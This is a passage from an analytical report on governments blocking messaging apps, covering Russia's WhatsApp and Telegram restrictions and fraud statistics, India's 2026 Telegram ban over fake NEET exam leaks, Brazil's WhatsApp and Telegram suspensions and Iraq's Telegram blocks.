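The daily figure is more informative about fraud, because a fraudster who calls a pensioner on WhatsApp needs her to be connected at the time. Someone who turns on a VPN twice a week to look at family photographs usually can't be reached.

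Max's lead in June needs the same caution. In August 2025 only about a fifth of the people who opened it during the month did so on a typical day. Someone who installed it because a school insisted and opened it once counts the same in the monthly figure as someone who uses it all day. OSW wrote in April 2026 that Max had failed to become popular even though 107 million people had registered. Two months later it had the largest monthly audience of any messaging app in Russia. Both statements may be true, and without recent daily figures it's hard to say how much private conversation has moved to Max.

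### VPNs, smaller apps and the return to WhatsApp

OSW estimated that at least 40% of Russians were using a VPN by April 2026. A VPN also let them reach other banned services. The daily reach of Discord, a chat service that Russia had blocked earlier, rose between January and May, while Telegram's halved.

Other people moved to foreign apps that Roskomnadzor hadn't blocked. The combined audience of these apps grew by 50% in the first quarter of 2026 and 26% in the second, according to data from the mobile operator MTS reported by Meduza. The Turkish app BiP more than doubled in the second quarter, to 4.3 million users, and the South Korean app KakaoTalk grew by 80%, to nearly 1.3 million. The American app imo was the largest, with 12.2 million, but had almost stopped growing. All of them remained small compared with Telegram, which suggests that most people preferred using a VPN or Max to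 persuading their contacts to join a new app.

WhatsApp then recovered slightly. Digital Budget, an analytics company, counts people who use the Android version at least once a month. By its count, WhatsApp fell from 82 million users in September 2025 to 57.9 million a year later, with the steepest losses in January and February. But the number rose by 1.7% in July 2026 and 4.4% in August, the first increases in a year, and fell by only 0.5% in September. In Sostav's *WhatsApp впервые за год нарастил аудиторию в России* (2026), experts attributed the recovery to people who had found other ways to connect and didn't want to give up a familiar app. WhatsApp may also have benefited because Max became harder to install when Apple and Google removed VK's apps from their stores that summer.

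Digital Budget also reports that Telegram grew from 91 million users to 114 million over the same year, which is very hard to reconcile with Mediascope's 75.7 million. Russia has roughly 146 million people of all ages, so nearly four in five would have to use Telegram on an Android phone. Digital Budget may count people with several devices more than once. Its figures are probably more reliable for the direction of change in WhatsApp's audience than for the size of any service's audience.

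### The most that a messenger ban could achieve

In November 2024 the central bank asked 429,063 people about their experience of fraud. About a third had encountered it that year, and 9% of those had lost money. *Кибермошенничество* (2025), the central bank's brochure on the results, gives these shares for how the fraudsters approached them:

- phone calls and text messages: 45.6%
- messaging apps: 15.7%
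- social networks: 10.3%
- email: 7.7%
- access to an account on the public services portal: 7.0%
- everything else, including fake websites and QR codes: 13.7%

Critics of the call restrictions cited the first two figures. Fraud by phone call and text was almost three times as common as fraud by messaging app, which contradicts the impression Roskomnadzor gave of where fraud takes place. However, Roskomnadzor had called the two apps the main "voice services" for fraud, and may have meant to exclude the ordinary phone network.

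In the accounting formula from the first section, 15.7% is s, the largest share of the fraud that a ban could remove. The central bank counted ₽6.33 billion stolen in the second quarter of 2025, the last before the restrictions. If fraud through messaging apps cost as much per case as other fraud, a ban could have prevented at most about ₽1 billion in losses a quarter. With the invented values for circumvention and displacement from the earlier example, it would have prevented about ₽300 million.

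The ceiling is approximate because the survey counted approaches rather than money lost, and because a single fraud may start with a text message and continue on WhatsApp. The central bank had put messaging apps' share at 12% in 2022 and 22.5% in 2023, so fraudsters can evidently change channels within a year without a ban. A higher true share would leave more room for the ban to help, but messaging apps would be the source of most fraud only if the share were several times higher.

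### Fraud losses before and after

The best regular series is the Bank of Russia's quarterly *Review of Reporting on Information Security Incidents Related to Funds Transfers*. It covers thefts that customers report to their banks, including transfers that fraudsters trick them into making. In the table below, the amounts stolen from individuals are the sum of the review's categories, except for two quarters. The figure for the end of 2025 is calculated from the 10.2% fall that the central bank announced in *Antifraud measures* (2026), and the latest figure comes from Kommersant.

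| Quarter | Restrictions | Reported thefts | Total stolen | Stolen from individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q2 | None on the two apps | 273,089 | ₽6.33bn | ₽6.02bn |
| 2025 Q3 | Calls, from August | 460,130 | ₽8.18bn | ₽7.94bn |
| 2025 Q4 | WhatsApp slowed from November | 541,163 | ₽7.94bn | ₽7.60bn |
| 2026 Q1 | Telegram slowed from February | 495,761 | ₽7.40bn | ₽6.82bn |
| 2026 Q2 | Telegram almost fully blocked | 458,655 | ₽7.35bn | ₽6.52bn |
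| 2026 Q3 | Both almost fully blocked | 477,400 | ₽7.25bn | ₽6.56bn |

Losses fell for four quarters in a row as the blocks tightened. For individuals, whom phone fraudsters mostly target, the year-on-year change depends on the quarter. They lost 17% less in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but 8% more in the second quarter of 2026, when Telegram was almost fully blocked, than in the second quarter of 2025, when both apps worked normally.

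The number of thefts is an even worse measure of fraud. It nearly doubled between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, mainly because banks added a button to their apps that lets customers report fraud in seconds. In *Banks prevent theft of ₽3.5 trillion in 2025 Q3* (2025), the central bank said that some large banks had introduced the button early. It became compulsory for all large banks on 1 October. People used it to report small thefts that they would once have ignored, and the average reported theft fell from about ₽23,200 in the second quarter to ₽14,700 in the fourth. The increase in reports therefore doesn't show that fraud got worse after the call restrictions. Prime's *Число мошеннических операций против клиентов банков РФ выросло до 477,4 тысяч* (2026) reported a further rise of only 4% in the latest quarter, when the button was no longer new.

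The button affects the amount stolen less, because small thefts add little money. Other changes at the banks affect it a great deal:

- From 1 September 2025, lenders had to wait four hours before paying out a consumer loan of ₽50,000 to ₽200,000, and 48 hours for a larger one. This gives a victim time to realise what is happening.
- From the same date, banks had to check cash machine withdrawals for signs of fraud. The central bank credits this and the loan rules with reducing large thefts, in its *Review of Authorised Frauds* for 2025.
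- On 1 January 2026 the list of warning signs that oblige a bank to stop a transaction grew from six to twelve. Banks temporarily blocked two to three million accounts and cards in the first weeks of the year, six to nine times the usual monthly number, according to www1.ru (2026).

The loan rules alone could explain most of the improvement. In 2024 borrowed money made up 37% of what fraudsters stole at large banks. In February 2026 the central bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, said the new measures had reduced fraud involving loans by 40% (Business Magazine, *Credit Fraud Falls by 40%*, 2026). If nothing else changed, that would reduce total losses by 0.37 × 0.40, or about 15%. This is close to the 17% fall in individuals' losses, and to the most a perfect messenger ban could have achieved. The periods don't match exactly, so the calculation shows only that the ban isn't needed to explain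 the fall.

Losses had also been falling before August 2025. The Bank of Russia counted ₽9.3 billion in the third quarter of 2024. *Authorised frauds* (2025) reported almost ₽6.9 billion for the first quarter of 2025, and losses then fell to ₽6.33 billion. Earlier quarters aren't comparable because a new law changed what banks had to report from 25 July 2024.

Fraud against companies had the opposite effect on total losses. It made up 5% of all losses in the second quarter of 2025 and 11.3% a year later, the latter according to the central bank's *Countering fraudulent transfers* (2026). Much of this fraud involved malware that employees received by email, which a block on WhatsApp can't prevent.

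The whole series also leaves out most of the money lost to fraud. The central bank counted ₽27.5 billion stolen from bank customers in 2024. The interior ministry put that year's losses from remote fraud at ₽200 billion (www1.ru, *Damage from fraudulent activities in Russia increased by 36% in 2024*, 2025), and Sberbank estimated ₽295 billion. Cash probably explains part of the gap. The central bank observed that when card fraud became harder, fraudsters persuaded victims to hand over banknotes, and those victims may never report a fraudulent transfer. If the new bank rules pushed more fraudsters towards cash, losses in the table would fall by more than the true losses did.

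Roskomnadzor restricted the two apps in the southern regions first, in October 2025, so fraud there could have been compared with fraud in the rest of the country. If fraud had fallen in the south that autumn and stayed level elsewhere, the national bank rules couldn't have explained the difference. But the central bank's quarterly tables cover only the country as a whole, so they don't allow this comparison.

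### Where the fraudsters went

Two months before the restrictions, Igor Lyapunov, head of the Russian security company Solar, called fraud on messaging apps the main threat of the year, but said that attackers would find a way to reach their victims even if the government blocked WhatsApp or Telegram (www1.ru, *The main cyber threat of 2025 has been named*, 2025).

People moved back to the phone network. Operators reported that ordinary voice traffic rose by as much as 25% after the August restrictions. In January 2026 Stanislav Kuznetsov, deputy chairman of Sberbank, said that fraudsters had followed with a new method, getting victims to call them, according to www1.ru's *Sberbank Warns of New Callback Scam* (2026).

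This fraud, as the central bank describes it, does not require a messaging app at any step. A caller claims to have a delivery of food or flowers and asks the victim to confirm it by reading out a code from a text message. Once the victim does, the line goes dead and a recorded voice warns that the caller was a fraudster. Then a text arrives, saying someone is trying to take out a loan in the victim's name or break into their public services account, and giving a number to ring for help. The people who answer persuade the frightened victim to move their savings to a "safe" account or hand them over in cash.

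This is good evidence that fraudsters could do without WhatsApp, but weaker evidence that the restrictions caused the change. The central bank saw callback scams grow over 2025 as a whole. In June 2025, when calls on both apps still worked, Kuznetsov described a fraud that also began with a worthless code for some service as the most common type, according to PLUSworld (2025).

The wider figures don't show clearly whether fraudsters became more or less active. In the second quarter of 2026, the Bank of Russia detected 28,678 attacks that relied on deceiving people, more than twice as many as in the third quarter of 2025. But over the year to mid-2026, the mobile numbers it identified as fraudulent fell from 19,094 a quarter to 7,159, and the attempted thefts that banks stopped fell from 38.7 million to 17.5 million. If fraudsters had simply returned to the mobile network, the central bank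 would probably have found more of their numbers. Callback scams may need fewer numbers because the victim makes the call, but the fall seems too large to dismiss on those grounds.

These numbers had also been falling already. Sberbank counted 8 to 10 million fraudulent calls a day in 2024 and 5 to 6 million in the first months of 2025. Kuznetsov said the amount stolen had nevertheless risen by 15% because the schemes had become more sophisticated. Reducing the number of calls may therefore do little to reduce losses.

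The central bank repeated its survey for 2025 with nearly 460,000 people. In *Who is most vulnerable to cyber fraud* (2026), it reported that 29% had encountered fraud, down from 34%, and that phone calls were still the main channel. Phishing links, fake QR codes and malware had all become more common, and malware led to a financial loss twice as often as a phone call did. Calls on WhatsApp and Telegram worked for more than seven months of the survey year, so the survey is limited evidence of the restrictions' effect, though its results fit the general pattern of fewer approaches by phone and a shift towards methods more likely to succeed.

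If the blocks did reduce fraud, the effect was small. Some of the fraud probably moved elsewhere, which would have weakened the effect, but the fall in fraudulent numbers gives some reason to think that the share that moved, d, was less than 1. Max may change this, because fraudsters go where potential victims are, and 86 million people now open Max every month. The police can deal with a domestic company more easily than with Telegram or Meta, but they would still need to find the fraudsters' accounts before the money is gone.

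### What the blocks cost

Russians who switched to ordinary phone calls lost end-to-end encryption, while those who kept using a VPN could no longer easily reach ordinary Russian websites. After the mid-April restrictions, OSW reported problems with online medical services, supermarkets and the railway's website, as well as with the large platforms that had received the ministry's instructions, so people had to turn the VPN off to buy a train ticket and back on to read their messages.

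In a survey by the Russian Union of Industrialists and Entrepreneurs, 85% of companies called the effects of the internet restrictions on their work "critical" or "significant". Those restrictions include the mobile internet shutdowns, one of which lasted nearly three weeks in central Moscow in March 2026, so the figure greatly overstates the effect of blocking WhatsApp and Telegram. The shutdowns are the main reason shops can't take card payments and taxis can't find their passengers.

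The political effects were probably not what the government wanted. Telegram had been one of its main propaganda channels. In the second half of March, before the block was complete, pro-government channels lost about 40% of their views and opposition channels only about 17%, according to data from Novaya Gazeta that OSW cites. Readers of opposition channels were more likely to have a VPN already, because the authorities had been blocking independent news sites for years. The restrictions therefore cut off loyal and apolitical readers first. OSW also links the restrictions to a fall in Putin's approval rating in the state pollster's surveys, from 75.1% in January to 67.8% in early April, though it acknowledges that the economy was worsening at the same time.

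The block deprived Russian soldiers in Ukraine of Telegram, which they had used to communicate at the front. In February a pro-war Telegram channel reported, and Mediazona confirmed, that units fighting there had also received instructions not to use Max, the government's replacement, because it wasn't secure enough.

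## India, 2023 and 2026: bans against militants and exam fraud

India has banned messaging apps both to stop small armed groups from communicating and to stop mass fraud. In 2023 the government blocked 14 lesser-known apps that, it said, militants in Jammu and Kashmir were using. In June 2026 it blocked Telegram for a week because fraudsters were using the app to sell fake copies of a medical entrance exam. The 2026 ban is much better documented because Telegram challenged it in court and the judge quoted the government's orders at length.

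### A cancelled exam and two frauds

The exam, known as NEET, decides who gets into India's medical colleges. The National Testing Agency, the public body that runs the exam, held it on 3 May 2026 and cancelled it on 12 May over a leak. DW reported that the cancellation set off protests, following media reports of student suicides. About 2.2 million candidates were due to sit the exam again on 21 June.

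Fraudsters therefore had 40 days to work on anxious candidates who had good reason to believe that exam papers leak. The main fraud was simple:

1. A Telegram channel with a name such as "PAPER LEAKED NEET" or "Private Mafia" announces that it has the resit paper.
2. A candidate who asks for proof must first send an old admit card and a WhatsApp number.
3. The seller asks for ₹14,000 to ₹25,000, or sometimes as much as ₹1 million, and supplies a bank account or a payment barcode.
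4. The candidate pays for a paper that the seller doesn't have. The seller then uses the candidate's admit card and number to deceive the next student.

Abhishek Singh, the head of the testing agency, gave these prices in a video quoted in The Statesman's *NEET-UG 2026 re-exam* (2026). He said elsewhere that the agency had checked every offer of a resit paper and found that all were fakes made with AI and other tools (Careers360, 2026).

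The second fraud relied on a Telegram feature that lets someone who runs a channel edit an old message, and even replace its attached file, while the message keeps its original date. In Singh's example, a message edited on the 4th looks exactly like one sent on the 1st. The National Testing Agency's *NTA Statement Regarding the Action on Telegram Platform in India* (2026) explains how fraudsters used this feature after several recent exams. They took a harmless message from before the exam, replaced its contents with the real question paper once the exam was over, and circulated the chat as evidence that they had the paper in advance.

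The trick gave sellers a false record of success to show their next customers. It also made the public think an exam had leaked when it had not, which alarmed a government that had just cancelled an exam.

One channel, "NEET Mafia", had about 18,000 subscribers. Police in Ahmedabad arrested members of a gang that ran eight channels, had moved about ₹15 million through fraudulent bank accounts and had contacted roughly a thousand phone numbers in a month. *India's Telegram Ban Was Temporary. The Power Behind It Is Not* (Gupta, 2026) reports that officials counted channels and bots (automated accounts) reaching about 146,000 accounts. That total equals nearly 7% of the candidates, though some subscribers may have been parents or belonged to several channels. It is about 0.1% of Telegram's 150 million Indian users.

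### The order and Telegram's reply

On 16 June the IT ministry used its emergency powers under Section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the government block information for reasons that include protecting public order. It ordered network operators and app stores to block Telegram within an hour and keep it blocked until 22 June, the day after the resit. It also ordered Telegram to disable message editing until 30 June.

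The ministry had tried narrower measures first. It met Telegram on 3 June, and on 9 June it sent the company a list of 1,300 links to channels, accounts and bots. Telegram told the Delhi High Court that it had disabled 900 of them. The judgment doesn't record what happened to the other 400. Telegram argued that the ministry should have kept requesting removals, because a full block harmed millions of students and teachers who used the app to share study material. It also argued that Section 69A covers specific pieces of information, not an entire platform.

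The government replied that removals didn't work because, when Telegram closed a channel, the channel's operators sent its subscribers to a copy under another name, often one prepared in advance. The testing agency said this had become more common as the resit approached. Officials added that they had asked Telegram at least 35 times since October 2024 to deal with various kinds of misuse.

Copied channels are an argument for a full block, because subscribers can follow a link from a closed channel to its replacement in seconds if Telegram still opens. The fraudsters had five days left to sell a paper that would be worthless after the exam, so even a brief block could prevent many sales. However, 35 of the 40 days between the cancellation and the exam had already passed.

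The testing agency called the block a last resort because action against individual channels hadn't been enough. But in the same statement it said that this action had contained the harm "to the extent it has".

### Why the Delhi High Court upheld the ban

In *Telegram FZ LLC & Anr. versus Union of India & Ors*, Justice Karia (2026) dismissed Telegram's challenge on 19 June, two days before the resit. He first held that the ministry had the power to block a whole service, because the Act's definition of "information" includes computer programs and software, and he saw no reason to exclude an app.

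Karia then applied a test that India's Supreme Court had set in 2020, in a case about internet restrictions in Kashmir. Under that test, a restriction on fundamental rights must have a legitimate aim, be rationally connected to that aim, be necessary, and be the least restrictive measure available. Karia found that protecting the exam and public order was a legitimate aim, and that blocking the app used for the fraud was connected to it. He accepted that removing individual channels had failed because of Telegram's design, which includes large public channels, bots and usernames that hide phone numbers. He considered the block narrow enough because it would last only until the day after the exam.

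The last two steps of this reasoning are the weakest. In Nishith Desai Associates' *Don't Shoot the Messenger*, lawyers at an Indian firm point out that the failure of one targeted measure doesn't show that every targeted measure would fail. A ban can be short and still affect far more people than it needs to. They list several alternatives that the judge didn't weigh:

- stopping the people behind the closed channels from opening new ones
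- hiding channels about the exam from Telegram's search
- disabling the links that moved subscribers from one channel to the next
- freezing the bank accounts and payment codes that collected the money

Nobody knows whether these measures would have worked either, and tracing operators takes time. But the testing agency first wrote to the ministry on 21 May, 26 days before the block. Intelligence agencies had already found that month that the suspicious channels were using a limited set of phone numbers, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Tells Meta, Google and Telegram to Pull Down Fake NEET Leak* (2026). Barring the holders of those numbers from creating channels might have prevented many of the copies, at least until they bought new SIM cards. Freezing the bank accounts looks more promising, because a fraudster who moves to WhatsApp still needs somewhere to receive victims' money.

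The Internet Freedom Foundation called the ban a "band aid solution". In a statement quoted in The Wire's *Government Blocks Telegram App Till June 22 Over NEET-UG Re-Test* (2026), it argued that leaks start with insiders and in the printing and transport of papers, and that Telegram is only the last stage of distribution. This is a good objection to treating the ban as a remedy for the May leak. It applies less to the June fraud, in which there was no real paper for an insider to leak.

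The foundation also complained that the government hadn't published its order. The order required secrecy, although the testing agency had announced it to the press. Karia partly remedied the lack of publication by quoting the reasons in his judgment, but by then the block had been running for three days.

Apar Gupta, the foundation's founder, is a lawyer who has challenged blocking orders. He observed that Karia never mentioned the 2015 Supreme Court judgment that upheld Section 69A because it read the blocking power narrowly. He expects the ministry to use the threat of a total block to win concessions from other companies. Nishith Desai Associates note that India holds many exams as important as this one, so the same reasoning could justify blocking Telegram for much of the year.

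### An uneven block that spread abroad

Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Indian Telegram Users Say They Can Still Access The App* that Telegram still worked for some users on the afternoon of 16 June. Journalists at the Free Press Journal opened a new account and sent messages without difficulty. This was only hours after the announcement, so it shows that the block was slow to take effect, not that it failed.

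Tests by OONI's volunteers provide better evidence. Xynou and Filastò (2026), in *India blocked Telegram during exams*, analysed a month of these tests on 75 Indian networks. Before 16 June, Telegram was reachable on the networks tested. After that date, every test on several networks showed signs of blocking. The evidence was strongest for four large operators, including Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel.

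The operators blocked Telegram in three ways. Reliance Jio and two others tampered with DNS. On other networks, connections to Telegram's IP addresses failed. Tatanet and Vodafone Idea let the connection begin, then cut it off once the phone sent its opening message. A VPN would have got round all three methods, and Telegram told the ministry it couldn't stop people from using one.

A smaller operator, Rcom, disrupted Telegram outside India. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which internet addresses they can deliver traffic to. At 07:17 UTC on 16 June, Rcom began announcing that it was the destination for several blocks of Telegram's addresses, so that it could attract and discard the traffic. *When Local Blocks Go Global* (Madory, 2026) traces how these announcements spread to foreign networks, some of which then sent their own users' Telegram traffic to India, where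 it was lost.

Telegram responded by announcing smaller blocks of the same addresses, because routers use the more specific route. Its traffic recovered until 16:14 UTC, when Rcom announced the smaller blocks too. The outage affected only a small part of Telegram's traffic worldwide. Telegram had published signed records of which networks may announce its addresses, and most international carriers reject announcements that don't match such records. Only 1.6% of the monitoring points that Madory used received the false route for one of the main address blocks.

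Engineers disagree about whether Rcom announced Telegram's addresses deliberately. Bhatia (2026), in *Telegram prefixes hijack by Rcom AS18101*, thought that someone had probably pasted the addresses into the wrong list. Bhatia argued that an operator trying to hijack the traffic would have disguised the announcement as Telegram's own to get past the filters. Madory thinks that Rcom made the announcements deliberately but let them out of India by accident. His explanation fits the timing better, because Rcom copied Telegram's countermeasure hours after its first announcement. Bhatia's argument still suggests that Rcom wasn't trying to cause outages abroad. Pakistan's largest operator made the same kind of mistake with YouTube in 2008, and an Iraqi block on Telegram leaked in 2023.

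### What happened at the resit and afterwards

More than two million candidates took the exam on 21 June, at 5,440 centres in India and 14 abroad, according to *NEET-UG re-exam* (2026). By the next morning, with the block still in force, a video was circulating on social media that claimed the paper had appeared on Telegram before the exam. The testing agency denied the claim, according to News On AIR's *NTA refutes claims of NEET UG 2026 Re-Examination question paper leak* (2026).

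A second claim spread a few days later, while the order against editing was still in force. A post on X alleged that a private Telegram group had sold the paper to more than 100 candidates for ₹25,000 each, and a user shared pictures of pages with Telegram watermarks. *NEET UG 2026* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the agency called the claim a rumour and said it would use the identification number visible on the paper to find the candidate who had received it in the exam hall. If that number was genuine, someone had probably photographed a real paper during or after the exam and passed it off as a leak, which doesn't require Telegram's editing feature.

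The ban therefore didn't prevent claims of leaks on Telegram, which could spread without the app. The agency was already denying similar claims in early June, before the ban, according to News On AIR's *NTA refutes claims regarding alleged leak or sale of NEET (UG) 2026* (2026). In 2024 it told the Supreme Court that a video of an earlier supposed Telegram leak was fake, according to SATHEE's *Video Alleging NEET-UG Paper Leak on Telegram Declared Fake*. The ban may still have reduced the number of claims, since two widely shared ones in a week are weak evidence of how many there would have been without it.

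They also don't show how much money candidates lost. The exam results can't show this, because a fake paper doesn't improve anyone's marks. The most useful evidence would be daily counts of complaints to the police or the cybercrime helpline from 16 to 21 June, sorted by the app the fraudster used and compared with the days before.

"The leaks just moved to other apps," Durov wrote, as quoted in Open Magazine's *‘Punishes 150M Users’: Telegram CEO Attacks India’s Temporary Ban*. He gave no figures and had an obvious interest in saying the ban had failed. Gupta wrote that students were using VPNs and other apps within a day, but did not say how many.

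There are better reasons to expect some displacement. In May, the government had asked Meta and Google, as well as Telegram, to remove fake leak channels, so the problem wasn't confined to one service. The sellers had also been collecting WhatsApp numbers from everyone who asked for proof, so they could keep talking to those candidates on WhatsApp, which was still legal, after Telegram was banned. Finding new victims would have been harder, because a list of numbers doesn't replace a public channel with 18,000 subscribers. The ban probably did more to protect candidates who hadn't yet contacted a seller than those who had.

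### Whether disabling editing would have been enough

The ministry could have disabled message editing and left Telegram open. Users couldn't have corrected their messages, but they could still have sent and received new ones.

It wouldn't have stopped the main fraud. Someone selling a nonexistent paper before an exam needs an audience and a bank account, and doesn't have to edit anything. Sellers could also keep showing customers the false evidence they had made after earlier exams.

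The order on editing was much more useful against fabricated leaks than the block was. Fraudsters can only insert the real questions once they have them, normally after the exam, and the block ended the day after the exam. The order on editing continued for another eight days. Singh had warned that fraudsters would probably try the trick again after the resit, according to Prokerala's *June 21 NEET re-test* (2026). But the order was also temporary. If Telegram restored the feature on 1 July, a channel's owner could then edit a message from 20 June, although an alleged leak would presumably attract less attention by then.

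A permanent and clearly visible record of edits would be a better solution. In June, people disagreed about how far Telegram already provided one. The director of one leading engineering institute said that users could edit a post without leaving any sign of the change. Another director demonstrated how to replace a PDF while keeping its date, but wouldn't reveal the method. Two teenagers who had exposed problems in another exam system disputed this. One posted the part of Telegram's public code that records the time of an edit, and the other posted a picture of a message marked "edited".

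Durov's statement suggests that both sides were partly right. He said Telegram was making the label "more visible to prevent backdating scams", so a label existed but fraudsters were getting past it. Telegram told the ministry that the change would take some time. If the label also showed the time of the last edit, anyone who opened the original message could see that the paper was added after the exam, though this would not stop doctored screenshots.

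### What the week cost

The testing agency apologised to the "lakhs of citizens" (hundreds of thousands) who used Telegram for legitimate purposes. The number was closer to 150 million. India is Telegram's biggest market by downloads, according to Fatimah (2026), in *India*.

The ban also harmed some of the candidates it was supposed to protect. Students in Kota, a city known for its coaching schools, told the news agency IANS (2026, *Students*) that they had used Telegram to get past papers and practice questions posted by their teachers. They lost access to these for the last five days before the exam. Several still supported the ban, though one pointed out that Discord, Snapchat and WhatsApp remained available.

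By a rough calculation, the ban was worthwhile on financial grounds only if it cost each user very little. The Ahmedabad gang moved about ₹15 million, or ₹0.10 for each of the 150 million users. If the ban had prevented losses equal to those from 100 such gangs, it would have saved ₹10 per user, and many people would surely pay more than that to keep their main study app or work chat for a week. The government could fairly reply that it was also trying to prevent panic and unrest, which are hard to value in money.

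Telegram began working again on 23 June. Google restored the app to its store that day, but it was still missing from Apple's at noon, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telegram Returns in India After Week-Long Ban Over NEET Fraud Concerns* (2026).

### The 14 apps blocked in 2023

The May 2023 ban also relied on Section 69A, but it targeted people who did not need a public audience. Indian security agencies said that militants in Jammu and Kashmir were using 14 apps to communicate with local supporters and handlers in Pakistan. The apps included Element, Briar and Threema, which offer end-to-end encryption, and imo, a more ordinary messaging and calling app. Officials also complained that the companies had no representatives in India who could receive police requests. Members of the Free Software Community of India challenged the blocking of Element and Briar in the Kerala High Court.

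Element and Briar are particularly hard to remove. Element is one of several apps for Matrix, an open network on which anyone can run a server, so a group can keep using the network through a different app and its own server. Briar, like Bitchat, has no central server and connects nearby phones directly. Over longer distances, it uses the anonymity network Tor. The code for Element and Briar is public.

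A militant cell needed even less effort, because WhatsApp and Signal remained legal. Its members only had to agree on a new app, whereas the exam fraudsters had to find thousands of strangers.

Indian officials have since reported finding encrypted Chinese-made handsets, known as Ultra sets, on militants killed in the region. These communicate by radio without relying on the mobile network, so blocking an app doesn't affect them. The groups may well have had the handsets before the ban, so the finds don't show that it caused anyone to switch.

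The ban could have helped the police if it pushed some militants from Briar to WhatsApp, because investigators could have asked WhatsApp for metadata, while Briar has no operator to ask. But those militants would have had to choose the more convenient app over the more private one, and handlers in Pakistan could have advised some of them against it.

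## Brazil, Iraq, France and Britain: pressure on the company

India's order of June 2026 aimed mainly to keep fraudsters and exam candidates apart for a few days. Other governments have blocked or threatened to block a messaging service to get something from the company that runs it, and expected to lift the ban once they got it. Such a ban can work even if most users get round it, because the company may give in to protect its business. But if the company is unable to do what the government wants, even a fully enforced ban can fail.

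The result therefore depends heavily on the request. Governments have mostly asked companies to do one of four things:

- Remove a public channel or close an account. Any operator can do this.
- Hand over account details, such as a phone number or IP address. An operator can do this if it keeps them.
- Hand over messages that people have already sent. Telegram can do this for ordinary chats that still exist, but WhatsApp can't.
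- Make future messages readable. A company can usually do this by rewriting its app, so refusing is a choice, though the change may make the app less secure for everyone.

### WhatsApp in Brazil

Brazilian judges shut down WhatsApp nationwide three times between December 2015 and July 2016. About 100 million Brazilians, roughly half the population, used it. Each time, a criminal court had ordered the company to provide messages or other data for an investigation and had not received them.

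| Start of suspension | Court | Length ordered | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2015 | São Bernardo do Campo, São Paulo state | 48 hours | about 12 hours |
| 2 May 2016 | Lagarto, Sergipe | 72 hours | about a day |
| 19 July 2016 | Duque de Caxias, Rio de Janeiro state | until WhatsApp complied | a few hours |

Higher courts ended all three blocks early. The appeals judge in the December case thought it unreasonable to punish millions of users for the company's inaction and suggested a larger fine instead. The May order came in a sealed case, according to a court notice quoted by the Supremo Tribunal Federal, Brazil's supreme court. In March, the judge who issued that order, Marcel Maia Montalvão, had ordered the arrest of Facebook's vice-president for Latin America, who spent a night in jail although WhatsApp ran separately from the rest of Facebook.

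Jan Koum, WhatsApp's co-founder, wrote in May 2016 that the company had repeatedly said it didn't have the information the court wanted, because it encrypted messages end to end and kept no chat history on its servers. That was a good answer in May, a month after WhatsApp finished encrypting its service. It was weaker the previous December, when many messages still travelled without end-to-end encryption and the company could probably have intercepted some of them.

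In July the judge in Duque de Caxias instead asked WhatsApp to turn off encryption for the people under investigation and divert their messages to the police in real time. WhatsApp had no way to do this, but it could have built one. Its real objection was to what that would do to everyone else's security.

Telegram said more than 1.5 million Brazilians joined it on the day of the December suspension. That was only about 1.5% of WhatsApp's users in the country, but most people expected the app back within two days and so had no reason to switch. Those who did switch gave the police no advantage, because although Telegram could read their ordinary chats, it seldom responded to foreign courts in those years.

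The suspensions are not known to have produced any of the messages the judges wanted, but they led to two cases on whether judges may order such suspensions. A political party, the PPS, brought one of them, ADPF 403, after the May order. The Supremo Tribunal Federal records that after the July order, the party reminded the court that it had asked for an end to suspensions of WhatsApp "por qualquer decisão judicial" (by any judicial decision). The court's president lifted the July suspension the same day. The other case, ADI 5527, challenges the parts of Brazil's 2014 internet law that judges had relied on.

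The judges in charge of the two cases voted in May 2020. Rosa Weber concluded that the internet law does not allow a court to demand the contents of end-to-end encrypted messages. She read its penalty of suspension as a punishment for companies that violate users' privacy, which would reverse the lower-court judges' argument. Edson Fachin reached a similar conclusion based on the constitution. His vote, published by the Supremo Tribunal Federal (2023), describes encryption as a way to protect rights that are essential to public life in a democracy.

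A third judge, Alexandre de Moraes, then asked for more time. In November 2024 the court put ADPF 403 on its agenda together with two cases about platforms' responsibility for what users post. It decided those two in June 2025 but did not rule on WhatsApp. Weber's and Fachin's votes therefore did not bind the lower courts.

### Telegram in Brazil

Moraes had much more success with Telegram. In March 2022, seven months before a presidential election, he ordered a nationwide ban because Telegram had not obeyed orders to remove accounts linked to a supporter of President Jair Bolsonaro. The Straits Times reported that the man was under investigation for spreading disinformation and threatening members of the court.

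Durov apologised within a day, saying that Telegram had missed the court's emails, and asked for time to put things right. The company removed the accounts, appointed a legal representative in Brazil and promised to monitor the country's 100 most popular channels, which was more than the court had originally asked for. Moraes lifted the ban on 20 March, three days after he had signed it. Most network operators had not yet carried it out, so almost nobody lost access.

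The two companies faced similar threats in the same country, but the courts wanted different things from them, which largely explains the different results. Telegram could close a public account in minutes without affecting anyone else. Bolsonaro had more than a million subscribers on the service, so the company also risked losing a large audience just before an election.

A second ban on Telegram, in April 2023, shows that a service without end-to-end encryption may also lack the data a court wants. A federal judge had demanded complete data on the members of neo-Nazi chat groups. Telegram told the police that the groups had been deleted and that it couldn't recover the information. If that was true, a ban of any length would have failed to produce the data. An appeals court lifted the ban after about three days but kept a heavy fine, which fell on the company rather than its users.

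### Iraq's three blocks

Iraq has blocked Telegram three times since 2023, and the first two blocks ended in an agreement with the company.

Iraq's communications ministry blocked Telegram in August 2023. It said the company had ignored repeated requests to close channels that were leaking state documents and Iraqis' personal data. The complaint had some independent support from the Digital Media Center, an Iraqi organisation that monitors social media. According to Rudaw's *Iraq says will lift ban on Telegram*, the center had documented dozens of channels that specialised in extortion and in leaking the data of thousands of people. The Internet Society's *Service blocking* dates the block to 5 August and reports that it affected every Iraqi network except one in the Kurdistan Region, which has its own government.

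The ministry lifted the block after about a week, saying Telegram had responded to demands to find the people behind the leaks. Telegram said it had removed several channels for breaking its rules, but that nobody had asked it for users' private data and it had given none. 964media's *Iraq restores Telegram after platform pledges compliance with legal requirements* also mentions only the removal of channels. The government got some leaks taken down, but it is much less certain that it got the leakers' names.

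The second block began in early April 2026. The digital rights group Tech 4 Peace noticed it on Friday 3 April, and officials did not explain it for three days. A government source then told Shafaq News that the aim was to disrupt armed factions' communications and reduce incidents involving drones (*Iraq blocks Telegram to curb armed group activity*, 2026). The source admitted that people could still reach the factions' channels through a VPN. Officials also cited new leaks of personal data and said that Telegram had again failed to close the channels responsible.

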